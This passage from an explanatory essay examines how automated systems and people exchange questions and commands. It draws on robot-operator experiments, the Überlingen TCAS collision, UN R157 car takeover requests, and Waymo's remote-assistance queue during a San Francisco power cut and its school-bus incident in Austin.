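| People correctly identified | 58.8% | 73.0% | 0.58 |
| Time to answer the robot, heavy traffic | 4.0 s | 3.6 s | 0.55 |
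| Time to identify armed people, light traffic | 4.0 s | 4.2 s | 0.08 |
| Time to identify armed people, heavy traffic | 6.0 s | 4.0 s | 0.85 |

The robot's reply made little difference when participants had time to spare. In heavy traffic, participants whose robot replied took two seconds longer to spot someone with a weapon. The robot's communication style did not affect how many suspicious vehicles they identified, which they could recognise at a single glance. Wright and colleagues conclude that the extra message mattered only when the other task also needed repeated attention.

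This interpretation makes sense, but most of the evidence for it is weak. Only one difference in the table, the one for armed people in heavy traffic, was statistically significant (p = 0.022). Wright and colleagues relied on effect sizes for the identification task because they had too few participants for the usual tests. They argue that medium and large effects suggest a real difference that a bigger sample would confirm. But small samples can also produce large effects by chance. With groups of 17 and 15, a rough 95% confidence interval around the 0.58 in the top row runs from about −0.1 to 1.3, so the true effect could be large or absent.

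Task load had clearer effects. Averaged over both groups, participants correctly identified 90% of armed people in light traffic and 81% in heavy traffic. False reports of stopped vehicles rose about fourfold in each group, with effect sizes above 2. A designer choosing between halving the operator's other work and trimming one message from each exchange should halve the other work.

Participants whose robot replied had longer blinks, which Wright and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater mental workload, but they did not report a higher workload. Those whose robot did not reply rated the task as more physically demanding, although both groups gave low ratings. Wright and colleagues suggest that hearing back from the robot made people feel more competent, so the work seemed easier. If so, an agent that waits for its operator to complain of overload may wait too long.

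Trust did not differ measurably between the two styles, even though the robot could contradict the participant. Wright and colleagues conclude that designers can give the agent the final say "with little concern" where this matters, but that the reply takes extra time and best suits work where timing isn't crucial. That condition is important because the two-second delay in spotting armed people arose when time was short.

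### The value of the answer

Both robot experiments left out the main reason for asking a question, which is to use the answer. In Wright and colleagues' simulation, the answers did not affect the mission's outcome, so correcting the robot prevented no mistakes and ignoring it did no harm. These studies help to estimate the downside of asking, but not the benefit, in the rule for when an agent should ask. To estimate the benefit, researchers would have to let the robot act on people's answers and then count the errors made by both the robot and the people.

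The participants could report what they saw and answer the robot's questions, but they also had no way to ask it questions, such as why it had taken someone for an intruder. A 2003 study by Fong, Thorpe and Baur, described by Wright and colleagues, suggests that many would not have asked. In that study, people guided a robot through a crowded area, and either side could ask questions. Most people answered the robot, though some finished what they were doing first. Nobody asked the robot anything. They thought they could tell how it was doing by watching it, and some misunderstood how it worked or why its questions mattered.

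The NASA pilots likewise rarely touched their sliders. People who are allowed to start an exchange may still not do so, and those who misunderstand the machine may see the least need to ask.

The best way to phrase a message may also differ between users. In another study that Wright and colleagues cite, Chinese participants trusted a robot more and accepted more of its suggestions when it spoke indirectly. German participants rated the indirect robot much lower and were less likely to follow it.

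### An agent with a voice

In the drone and robot experiments, people had to read messages when they also needed to look at something else. Speech might reduce this conflict. *Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2021) draws on theories of attention which hold that people can listen while looking more easily than they can look at two things at once.

Twenty-four participants did a computer task in which the software took on varying amounts of the work. The experiment compared an agent that communicated only through graphics with one that also spoke. The spoken messages were short and came about once a minute. Some acknowledged an action, and others gave information, warnings or advice. Where possible, each message contained only two pieces of information, because British aviation guidance recommends plain, brief speech.

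Participants performed better with the voice and felt more like they were working in a team. The experiment compared speech with silence, so it supports having the agent speak to the person, but it does not test whether dialogue is better than well-timed announcements. Limiting how often the agent spoke may also have helped, since participants at NASA's ground station had complained of too many announcements.

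Participants in the experiment also consistently followed the agent's advice on decisions, even when this led them to change their approach and take more risks. That may have been sensible in a task where the voice improved their results. They were free to refuse the advice, but that freedom mattered less once they were in the habit of agreeing. If the same habit formed in a control room, operators might accept a bad recommendation as readily as a good one.

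### From scripted agents to language models

None of these experiments used a language model. The drone crews worked with an ACT-R program or a person imitating one, and the robots offered fixed questions and buttons. Some results depended on limits that current software no longer has. The hidden pilot in Bhatti and colleagues' experiment ignored misspelt or unclear messages, as its script required, but a language model would usually understand them. People would need less training to write to such an agent and could correct it in their own words.

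The burden of answering is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the person's limited attention. Someone reading a robot's question cannot watch the street at the same time, however well the robot writes. Fluency could even add to the burden, since a language model can easily produce a paragraph where the Army's robot displayed a line and two buttons. Speech would help only when the operator was not already listening to something else.

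It is harder to predict whether a language-model pilot would push information at the right time. It could be given a description of all three jobs, which the ACT-R pilot lacked, and infer that the photographer needs to know about a change of altitude. But it would also need current information about what the photographer had already seen, and a reason to write before anyone asked. A model that only replies to messages would be as passive as the ACT-R pilot, while one instructed to share anything relevant might send too many messages. The language-model assistant that weighed the value of each question before asking it shows that software can be selective, but it was tested on household preferences and without a second teammate.

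The drone task would make a good test of whether initiative spreads between teammates. The same language model could play the pilot in two sets of teams, with equal flying skill and knowledge, and navigators and photographers would receive the same description of it. In the first set the pilot would volunteer information, and in the second it would only answer questions. If navigators and photographers volunteered more information to each other in the first set, the pilot's initiative would be the likely cause, because nothing else about the pilot would differ.

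## Collision warnings and takeover requests, when only seconds remain

A drone crew in the laboratory lost some points when a message came late, but a late message in an airliner or on a motorway can kill people, and there may not be time for a question and an answer. Designers of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft and lane-keeping systems for cars have therefore reduced the exchange to a command or a request, and moved most of the discussion to before or after the event.

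### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board both aircraft died. The planes had been cruising at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, under the control of the Swiss centre in Zurich. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

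One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while his colleague rested. He was working at two desks with two radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus took up much of his attention. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode, and he did not know that this had removed the visual conflict warning from his screen. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup was faulty.

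Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It first warns the crew that another aircraft is near ("traffic, traffic"). If the danger grows, it commands them to change height ("climb, climb").

| Seconds left | What happened | Who lacked what information |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic. | The controller received no warning. |
| 43 | The controller began instructing the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet. | The Boeing crew could hear him, but he did not mention either aircraft's position. |
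| 36 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. | The controller knew of neither command, and neither crew heard the other's. |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledged it. | He did not know that the Boeing was also starting down. |
| 22 | TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend faster. | The controller and the Tupolev crew did not know. |
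| 19 | The controller told the Tupolev crew about traffic on their right at 36,000 feet. | The Boeing was on their left and had already descended about 400 feet. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reported a "TCAS descent". | The controller missed it because the Airbus was calling on his other frequency. |
| 8 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster. | The controller had turned to the Airbus and believed he had solved the problem. |
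| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. | |

The Tupolev crew discussed the contradiction. Three seconds after TCAS commanded a climb, the copilot pointed out that it "says 'climb'". He was sitting behind the two pilots at the controls and had no official duties on that flight. The instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The copilot asked whether they should descend, but the controller's second instruction ended the conversation. When TCAS commanded a faster climb, the copilot spoke up again, but nobody responded.

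### Why TCAS issues commands

TCAS uses signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft to calculate their distance, height and closing speed. It updates the time to the closest approach every second. At cruising height, it issues a warning when 48 seconds remain and a command when 35 remain. The two aircraft's computers coordinate by radio so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend. The design assumes that pilots will start responding within five seconds, or within two and a half if a follow-up command calls for a faster climb or descent.

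A TCAS command leaves no time for discussion. The BFU calls TCAS the "last line of defence" because it issues a command only when other protections, such as the controller's instructions, have failed or are not working well enough. A crew that stopped to check with the controller could use up the time needed for the manoeuvre. At Überlingen, the aircraft were approaching each other in the dark at more than 360 metres per second, too fast for either crew to avoid the other by eye. As the calculation for Electric Elves showed, there is little use in asking a question when the answer has almost no chance of arriving before the deadline.

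Discussion could also undermine the coordination between the aircraft, because each crew's command is safe only if the other crew does not make the same manoeuvre. The investigators concluded that the Boeing crew had reacted correctly. Russia disagreed in a statement published with the report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, arguing that the Boeing crew had heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend and so had a real chance to avoid the collision.

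The investigators' view is more convincing. The captain was flying alone when the command came because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, and the controller had not said where the Tupolev was. If the captain had worked out that the Tupolev was descending and climbed instead, and the Tupolev crew had then obeyed their own command, both aircraft would have been climbing towards the same point.

The system had a serious weakness when one crew did not comply. The computers exchanged data, but the software could not determine why the Tupolev was descending or whether its crew would change their minds. Fourteen seconds after its first command, the Boeing's computer called for a faster descent, and the height difference between the aircraft shrank when the crew complied. The software could reverse a command only after the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction.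 It never did so because they descended almost level with each other.

A later version of the software, TCAS II version 7.1, improved the reversal logic for when two aircraft climb or descend together at nearly the same height. European rules have required this version on airliners since December 2015. The fix needs no new dialogue with the pilots, because the computer can infer from the aircraft's movement that a crew is not following its command.

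### Which instruction to obey

In 2002 the rules for pilots were contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. It prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but elsewhere described the response to a command as a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow a TCAS command even if it conflicted with the controller's clearance.

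International procedures did not resolve the conflict. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". American guidance from 2001 was clearer. Pilots were to respond to a command at once unless doing so would endanger the flight or they could definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

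Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands even if a controller gave a contrary instruction before, during or after them. The only exception would be a manoeuvre too dangerous to carry out. ICAO's procedures now include this requirement, with an exception if following the command would endanger the aircraft. They also state that pilots must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command.

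Because opposite manoeuvres are banned, a pilot can refuse a command without cancelling the other aircraft's escape. If one crew is climbing and the other stays level, the two aircraft still move apart in height, but they may not if both climb. Under German guidance from 2000, a pilot who decided against a command was already not supposed to do the reverse.

Controllers also have to know when to stop giving instructions. Under procedures already in force in 2002, a controller who hears that a crew is following a TCAS command must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew returns to its clearance. Until then, the controller is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. But the rule only takes effect when the pilot reports the command, and the Boeing crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it. The captain was busy flying alone,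 and then others were using the frequency. The BFU considered the delay too long in general but accepted that the crew had reported as early as they could.

### Dialogue or a notice to the controller

An earlier conversation between the Tupolev crew and the controller could have prevented the collision. The crew noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display 134 seconds before the collision, when it was about 27 nautical miles away, and discussed it among themselves. The investigators calculated that the controller could have kept the aircraft properly separated with a normal descent if he had ordered it at least 103 seconds before the collision. The crew therefore had about half a minute in which a question such as "Do you have traffic at our level?" could have alerted him in time.

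They had little reason to suspect that he had missed the conflict. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, was more critical in its statement in the appendices, arguing that the Tupolev crew had the information they needed before the first TCAS warning but did not develop a shared understanding of the situation or foresee the need to act.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, across the German border, also knew about the danger because their own system warned them 128 seconds before the collision. They tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through. The Tupolev crew, by contrast, had a working channel to the controller but did not use it to raise the problem.

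The controller needed to know about the TCAS commands but didn't need to discuss them. The aircraft could have notified him automatically, but the function for sending such notices to controllers was not yet in use. The BFU later recommended that ICAO develop it.

It is uncertain whether a notice would have reached him in time. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds. Based on the times in the report, a notice sent with the next update could have appeared about 32 seconds before the collision, three seconds before he repeated his instruction. Three seconds was too short to work out a new plan for both aircraft, but perhaps long enough to keep him from repeating the instruction. The investigators doubted that he could have worked out a reliable new instruction even after the following update, 20 seconds before the collision.

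If the controller had not repeated his instruction to descend, the Tupolev crew would have had a few more seconds to reconsider, which might have made a difference. One second before the controller repeated it, the pilot pulled back on the control column. The investigators believed that the pilot was only steadying the descent, but they also considered that he might have been reacting to TCAS or to the copilot's remark. The repeated instruction ended the crew's discussion and confirmed their decision to descend.

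But a warning works only if someone notices it. An audible conflict alarm sounded once in the Zurich control room, 32 seconds before the collision. Nobody noticed it, and nobody had to acknowledge it. The BFU recommended an alarm that continues until the controller acknowledges it. This would be harder to miss, but it would also interrupt a controller who may be talking to another aircraft.

A clear and practised rule would have helped more than either a late dialogue or a notice. According to Switzerland, simulations showed that the first two TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The Boeing pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator. The Tupolev pilots had studied the system and trained on the ground, but their airline had no simulator equipped with it. Even so, they might well have climbed if the controller had not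 spoken first, as the investigators assume. A notice to the controller would therefore have been a useful second protection, provided it reached him before his first instruction or stopped him from repeating it.

### Takeover requests in automated cars

A pilot who receives a TCAS command only has to carry out a decision that has already been made. A driver who is asked to take over from an automated car still has to decide what to do. This requires more understanding of the situation, and the driver may have been doing something else when the request came.

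The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes on a motorway. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The original version took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157* on GlobalAutoRegs, a register of vehicle rules. Amendments adopted in June 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments*, 2022). The amendments took effect in January 2023.

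The table follows the sequence in the original regulation, with its time limits.

| Situation | What the car does | When |
|---|---|---|
| An event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit | Requests a takeover | Early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather | Requests a takeover | When it detects the event |
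| The driver doesn't respond | Makes the request more insistent, with vibration or another signal the driver can feel | Within 4 seconds of the request |
| The driver still doesn't respond | Begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, slowing towards a stop | No sooner than 10 seconds after the request, unless a severe failure requires it |
| A collision is imminent | Brakes hard or swerves | Without waiting for the driver |

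The car must keep driving while the driver has time to respond to a takeover request. Any built-in screen the driver was using for another activity must switch off as soon as the request begins, which removes a distraction. The request has to show hands and a steering wheel, but explanatory words or symbols are optional, so a driver may learn that they need to take over without learning why.

The driver can also start a change of control. The driver can override the system by steering firmly enough, switch it off with a dedicated control, or take over with the pedals while holding the wheel. But the car may reduce or block the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. Here the regulation gives the car more authority than TCAS, which cannot stop a pilot from pushing the control column the wrong way.

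A planned takeover leaves time for a more useful exchange. A car that will reach its exit in three minutes could tell the driver now and explain why, then repeat the message closer to the exit. An unplanned event may leave time only for the required signal. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. If an obstacle is closer than that, the car has to handle the danger itself, because the driver may not be ready in time.

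### How long drivers take

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, combines 129 studies of how quickly drivers resume control. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average across the experimental conditions, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20 seconds.

Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a task that made them look away from the road. Requests that drivers could hear or feel brought faster responses than requests they could only see. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so adding a second or two to the average cannot be relied on to cover nearly everyone.

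The average of 2.7 seconds makes ten seconds look misleadingly generous, because many of the experiments put drivers in urgent situations where they had to act quickly. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers resume control at their own pace in a simulator when nothing was going wrong. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some of them might have been faster in an emergency, but the longest times suggest that people do not always feel ready within ten seconds.

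Drivers can take over quickly and still drive poorly. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds made decisions sooner but generally drove worse afterwards. A driver who touches the wheel has responded, but may not have checked the next lane or understood why the car issued the request.

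Weaver and DeLucia (2022) examined both the speed and quality of takeovers in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*. Doing other tasks made drivers' takeovers worse, especially when those tasks used the same abilities as driving, such as vision. They found only weak evidence that less warning time also made takeovers worse. The kinds of extra information that researchers had tried giving drivers during the takeover made no difference to performance.

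The last result suggests that adding an explanation to an urgent request is not an easy fix, though a better design might still help. A driver who is finding the wheel and checking the road has little attention left for a sentence about missing lane markings. The car could give that information earlier if it detects that the markings are fading, or it could keep control for longer while the driver takes in the situation.

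### Before, during and after

Aircraft and cars suggest a practical pattern for urgent decisions. The parties settle in advance who will do what. In an emergency, the machine gives a short command or acts automatically, and the person can override it within limits. Afterwards, the person and anyone else affected learn what happened.

People need to practise the agreement as well as read it. Pilots need to know that TCAS outranks the controller before the two contradict each other. The agreement must also cover everyone who can intervene, because part of the Tupolev crew's problem was that the controller kept speaking without knowing that TCAS had issued a command. In a car, the driver needs to know beforehand what a takeover request sounds and feels like, and what the car will do if nobody responds.

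The explanation afterwards is the least developed part of the pattern. TCAS announces "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed. The Boeing's operator required its crews to tell the controller as soon as they could and to send the authorities a written report after the flight. These messages record the event but do not necessarily explain why TCAS commanded a climb or a descent. At Überlingen, investigators had to recover data from a damaged memory chip to reconstruct the TCAS commands.

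An ordinary driver needs a simpler explanation. If a car brakes hard on a road that looks empty, the driver should be able to find out later whether it detected a pedestrian or mistook a shadow for one. The regulation already requires the car to store a record of takeover requests, overrides and emergency manoeuvres, but a list of events is more useful to an investigator than to a driver. The car would also have to save what it detected at the time, since an explanation produced later could sound convincing but be wrong. The driver could then decide whether to use the system on that road again, and the manufacturer could correct the fault.

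### Whether the right to override means anything

A right to override may be of no use if the person has no time to understand what is happening. The BFU accepts that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but adds that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The Überlingen collision makes this objection more serious, because the Tupolev crew could disregard TCAS and wrongly did so.

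A person can have a good reason to refuse a machine's command without understanding how the machine chose it. The Tupolev's manual ranked ground warnings above TCAS commands, so a pilot who heard both at once could follow the ground warning without knowing how TCAS had reached its decision. American guidance gave two similarly clear reasons for refusing, which were that the manoeuvre would be unsafe or that the crew could definitely see the other aircraft and stay clear of it. Pilots can practise recognising a few reasons like these until they can act on them within seconds.

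This reply works better for pilots than for drivers. A trained pilot who refuses a command for a recognised reason is making a decision, whereas a driver who looks up from a screen two seconds before a crash may only be reacting. The driver should still be able to take control, because the car may have made an obvious mistake, such as steering towards a barrier. But designers should not treat this as a reliable safeguard, and it would be unfair to blame a driver who fails to take control.

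Simulator tests could show how much an override helps. Researchers would make the system fail in some trials and work properly in others, then count how often people correctly take over and how often they interfere with a correct action. If people correct few failures and often interfere with correct actions, designers should improve the automatic response or give people more warning, rather than rely on the override for safety.

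## Waymo's cars and the people who answer their questions

An automated car can prompt a driver inside it to take over. Waymo's taxis have no driver, so they send questions to people in distant offices, who answer without steering the car. Waymo calls this remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026. The fleet had about 3,000 cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

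### How a car asks for help

The car starts the exchange. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, explained that the software contacts an assistant in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if it could proceed confidently without it. For example, at roadworks where cones are arranged oddly, it may send a question about which lane they close. Other requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean.

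The request goes to an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of question. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The assistant can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software then decides whether to follow the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

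The software stays in control and keeps reassessing the scene while it waits for an answer. McNamara writes that answers take seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. However, a car with a question about a junction with a dark traffic signal waits there until an assistant answers, according to a Waymo filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state.

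Assistants give advice only when the software requests it, and they do not monitor particular cars. After each answer they return to a pool, so the next question from the same car will probably go to someone who knows nothing about the trip. NASA found that helpers with good displays could catch up on a flight quickly, which gives this arrangement some support. The closest Waymo comes to remote driving is a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

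The idea is older than driverless taxis. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) proposed that a robot should treat its operator as an "imprecise, limited source of information", much like its other unreliable components. In *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong and colleagues, 2003), eight volunteers guided a robot through a crowded area. One tired of the robot's questions and ignored them until it refused to move without an answer. Another, asked to set a temperature limit, chose a very high one so that the robot would not bother her again. The study did not measure performance, but these reactions suggest that too many questions can make the answers worse as well as slower. Fong and colleagues concluded that human help is a limited resource that designers have to manage carefully.

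### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

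Waymo had 829 cars in the area affected by the December power outage at some point between noon and 11 p.m. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, using the company's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

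The city also had trouble starting an exchange with Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. The mayor finally contacted Waymo's executives himself. The dispatchers knew where cars were blocking emergency crews, and Waymo needed that information to decide which cars to move first, but the hotline was overloaded too.

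### Why harmless questions became a queue

At the hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had coped at first, but that requests overloaded the assistants as the evening went on. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Its figures are illustrative, although 800 cars is close to the number in the affected area.

Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, and each question takes an assistant one minute to answer. The assistants can then answer 20 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for an average of 80 minutes between questions, so the fleet asks about 10 a minute. If the questions arrive independently, fewer than one in 200 has to wait for a free assistant.

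Then the power fails, and each car has a question after every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet now asks about 40 questions a minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest ask only 20 a minute. From then on, the average wait for an assistant is:

W = N/C − T − s

N is the number of cars, C is the number of questions the assistants can answer per minute, T is the driving time between questions, and s is the time it takes to answer one. Here the wait is W = 800/20 − 20 − 1 = 19 minutes, and about 380 cars are waiting at any moment. Ten more assistants would cut the wait to just under six minutes. Cutting it to less than a minute would take about 40 assistants, twice the normal number.

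The normal staffing is adequate only because the cars usually have unrelated problems, such as strange cones or a lorry blocking the way, and so rarely need help in the same minute. In a power cut, hundreds of cars have a question at once. The expected delay d in the rule for when an agent should ask then depends on how many other cars are asking, which a single car cannot work out from its own surroundings.

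But the cars are also sending nearly the same question, so one message could answer most of them. If Waymo tells the whole fleet that the power is out, a car needs to send a question only when its junction is unusual, such as when a police officer is directing traffic.

### Staffing or software

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His explanation is only partly convincing, because managers decide how many assistants are on duty, but the software kept a car at the junction until one of them answered. The first version of Friday, the office assistant in Electric Elves, had the same weakness because it waited indefinitely for its user.

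In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith argues that what a car does while it waits should affect its level on the industry's scale of driving automation. A level 4 car can bring itself to safety without human help. If a car just pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

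Smith also suspected that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might clear one car to go while the car in front was still waiting for an answer. His other guess was that the cars had rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo later described a backlog of requests, which makes rejected advice less likely as the main cause but does not rule it out.

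Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's cars can likewise look for a place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. In San Francisco, the cars seem to have stayed connected but received answers too late. Unless a very late answer triggers the same response as a lost connection, a car can remain in a junction even though its backup plan works as designed.

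### What Waymo changed

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began sending the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark signals more decisively. Jain told the hearing that cars alerted to a region-wide outage would not need to contact an assistant at dark signals. The company also added a system for deciding which problems to deal with first and gave its hotline staff more training.

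The alert replaces hundreds of separate questions with one message, so it should prevent the same queue from forming again. It also removes the assistants' check on the cars. Whether this makes the junctions less safe depends on how often the assistants had been correcting the cars, which Waymo does not report in its account of the power cut.

Another emergency could still lead hundreds of cars to send requests about a different problem at once. After an earthquake, for example, many might request help determining whether a damaged road is passable, and the answer would differ from street to street. Smith calls for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed assistants, lost communications and cars blocking the road. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many cars each assistant supports or when it would have more capacity for emergencies, so outsiders cannot judge how many simultaneous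 requests it could handle.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Three weeks after answers came too late in San Francisco, a Waymo car in Texas received a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, published a preliminary account of the Texas incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

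At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

A Waymo car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed the bus, the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

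The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. A "No" could therefore mean that the assistant saw some other vehicle or a school bus with its signals off. Two separate questions would have shown the software which fact the assistant disputed. One of Fong and colleagues' volunteers similarly complained that the robot's question "Can I drive through?" did not make clear enough what the robot meant to drive through.

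### Whether the car should have objected

Waymo says its software can reject an assistant's advice. This safeguard works best when the assistant suggests a path, because the car can check the path for cyclists and other obstacles. It is weaker when the assistant supplies a fact, since the car may have asked because its sensors couldn't settle the question. A collision check may also show no danger in passing a stopped bus until a child steps into the road.

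Whether the car had grounds to object depends on how strong its own evidence was. Suppose its sensors put the chance of active signals at 90%, and assistants are right 98% of the time, whatever the true answer. Bayes' rule, which combines earlier evidence with new evidence, gives the chance that the signals are active despite a "No":

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is far too high for driving past a bus that is loading children. If the chance based on the sensor data had been only 50%, the same answer would have lowered it to 2%. These percentages are invented, and the NTSB has not reported the real ones. But they show that a car with strong evidence should not disregard that evidence because of one answer, even from someone who is usually right. When the assistant is less reliable than the software, asking can make the decision worse.

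Staying put would have done little harm, because the car was empty and the bus would soon have moved on. The car could have replied, "I detect an extended stop arm. Can you see it?" This would have pointed the assistant to the evidence and given them a chance to correct a mistake. The software could also have asked a second assistant. If that person also answered "No", the chance that the signals were active in the example would fall from 16% to about 0.4%, provided the two assistants' mistakes were independent. They might not be if both were looking at the same unclear video.

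A car that never accepted correction might stay stopped because it mistook a picture on the side of a lorry for a stop sign. A reasonable compromise would be for the car to object once, with its evidence, and pass the question to a more senior person if the disagreement continues. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's approach, says the software can ask for clarification or refuse guidance when there is a mismatch. The NTSB's account mentions only one question and one answer.

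Investigators have not yet published what the software had detected, what the assistant saw on the screen, or why the assistant answered "No". They also have not said how long the answer took or what the car would have done without one. Haste may explain the answer, since Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, but nothing published so far shows that it did. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

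### The wider school-bus record

The wrong answer explains only one of many violations. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen in Austin by January 2026. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were on the road, but Waymo refused. In December, the company had recalled 3,067 cars to fix software that could let them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping.

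Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS that none of the events had involved a collision and that Waymo's cars perform better around school buses than human drivers. He also praised the school district's reported success in reducing human drivers' violations, which had been above 10,000 a year. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars may commit about ten times as many violations as human drivers, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Because human drivers encounter far more buses, a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus rather than the total.

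Koopman's stronger point is that Waymo continued to operate near school buses after its fixes had failed. He thinks that companies need clear criteria for when to suspend operations, and that regulators could adapt the points system under which human drivers lose their licences.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, later raised similar doubts about the fix. On 9 November 2026, it opened a review, covering 2,895 cars, of whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the new software was fully installed.

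### The Senate inquiry and new rules

In a 2026 inquiry into remote assistance, Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies and published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Only Waymo had assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's licence but not an American one. Tesla disclosed that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

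Markey's office also criticises transmission delays. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The difference matters little for a stationary car whose question takes seconds to answer. The office cites research showing that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has set a limit for remote assistance. The office is also concerned about overseas staff, but the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, and Waymo reserves its more complex and urgent tasks for an American team.

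Waymo's refusal to disclose how often people intervene is more serious. The company argues that the raw number of requests reveals little about its software, because the car usually resolves the question itself. That is fair, and a cautious car may ask more often than a less cautious one. But Waymo could publish how many questions people answer, how long the cars wait and how often the answers are wrong. These figures would let outsiders estimate whether asking makes the cars safer.

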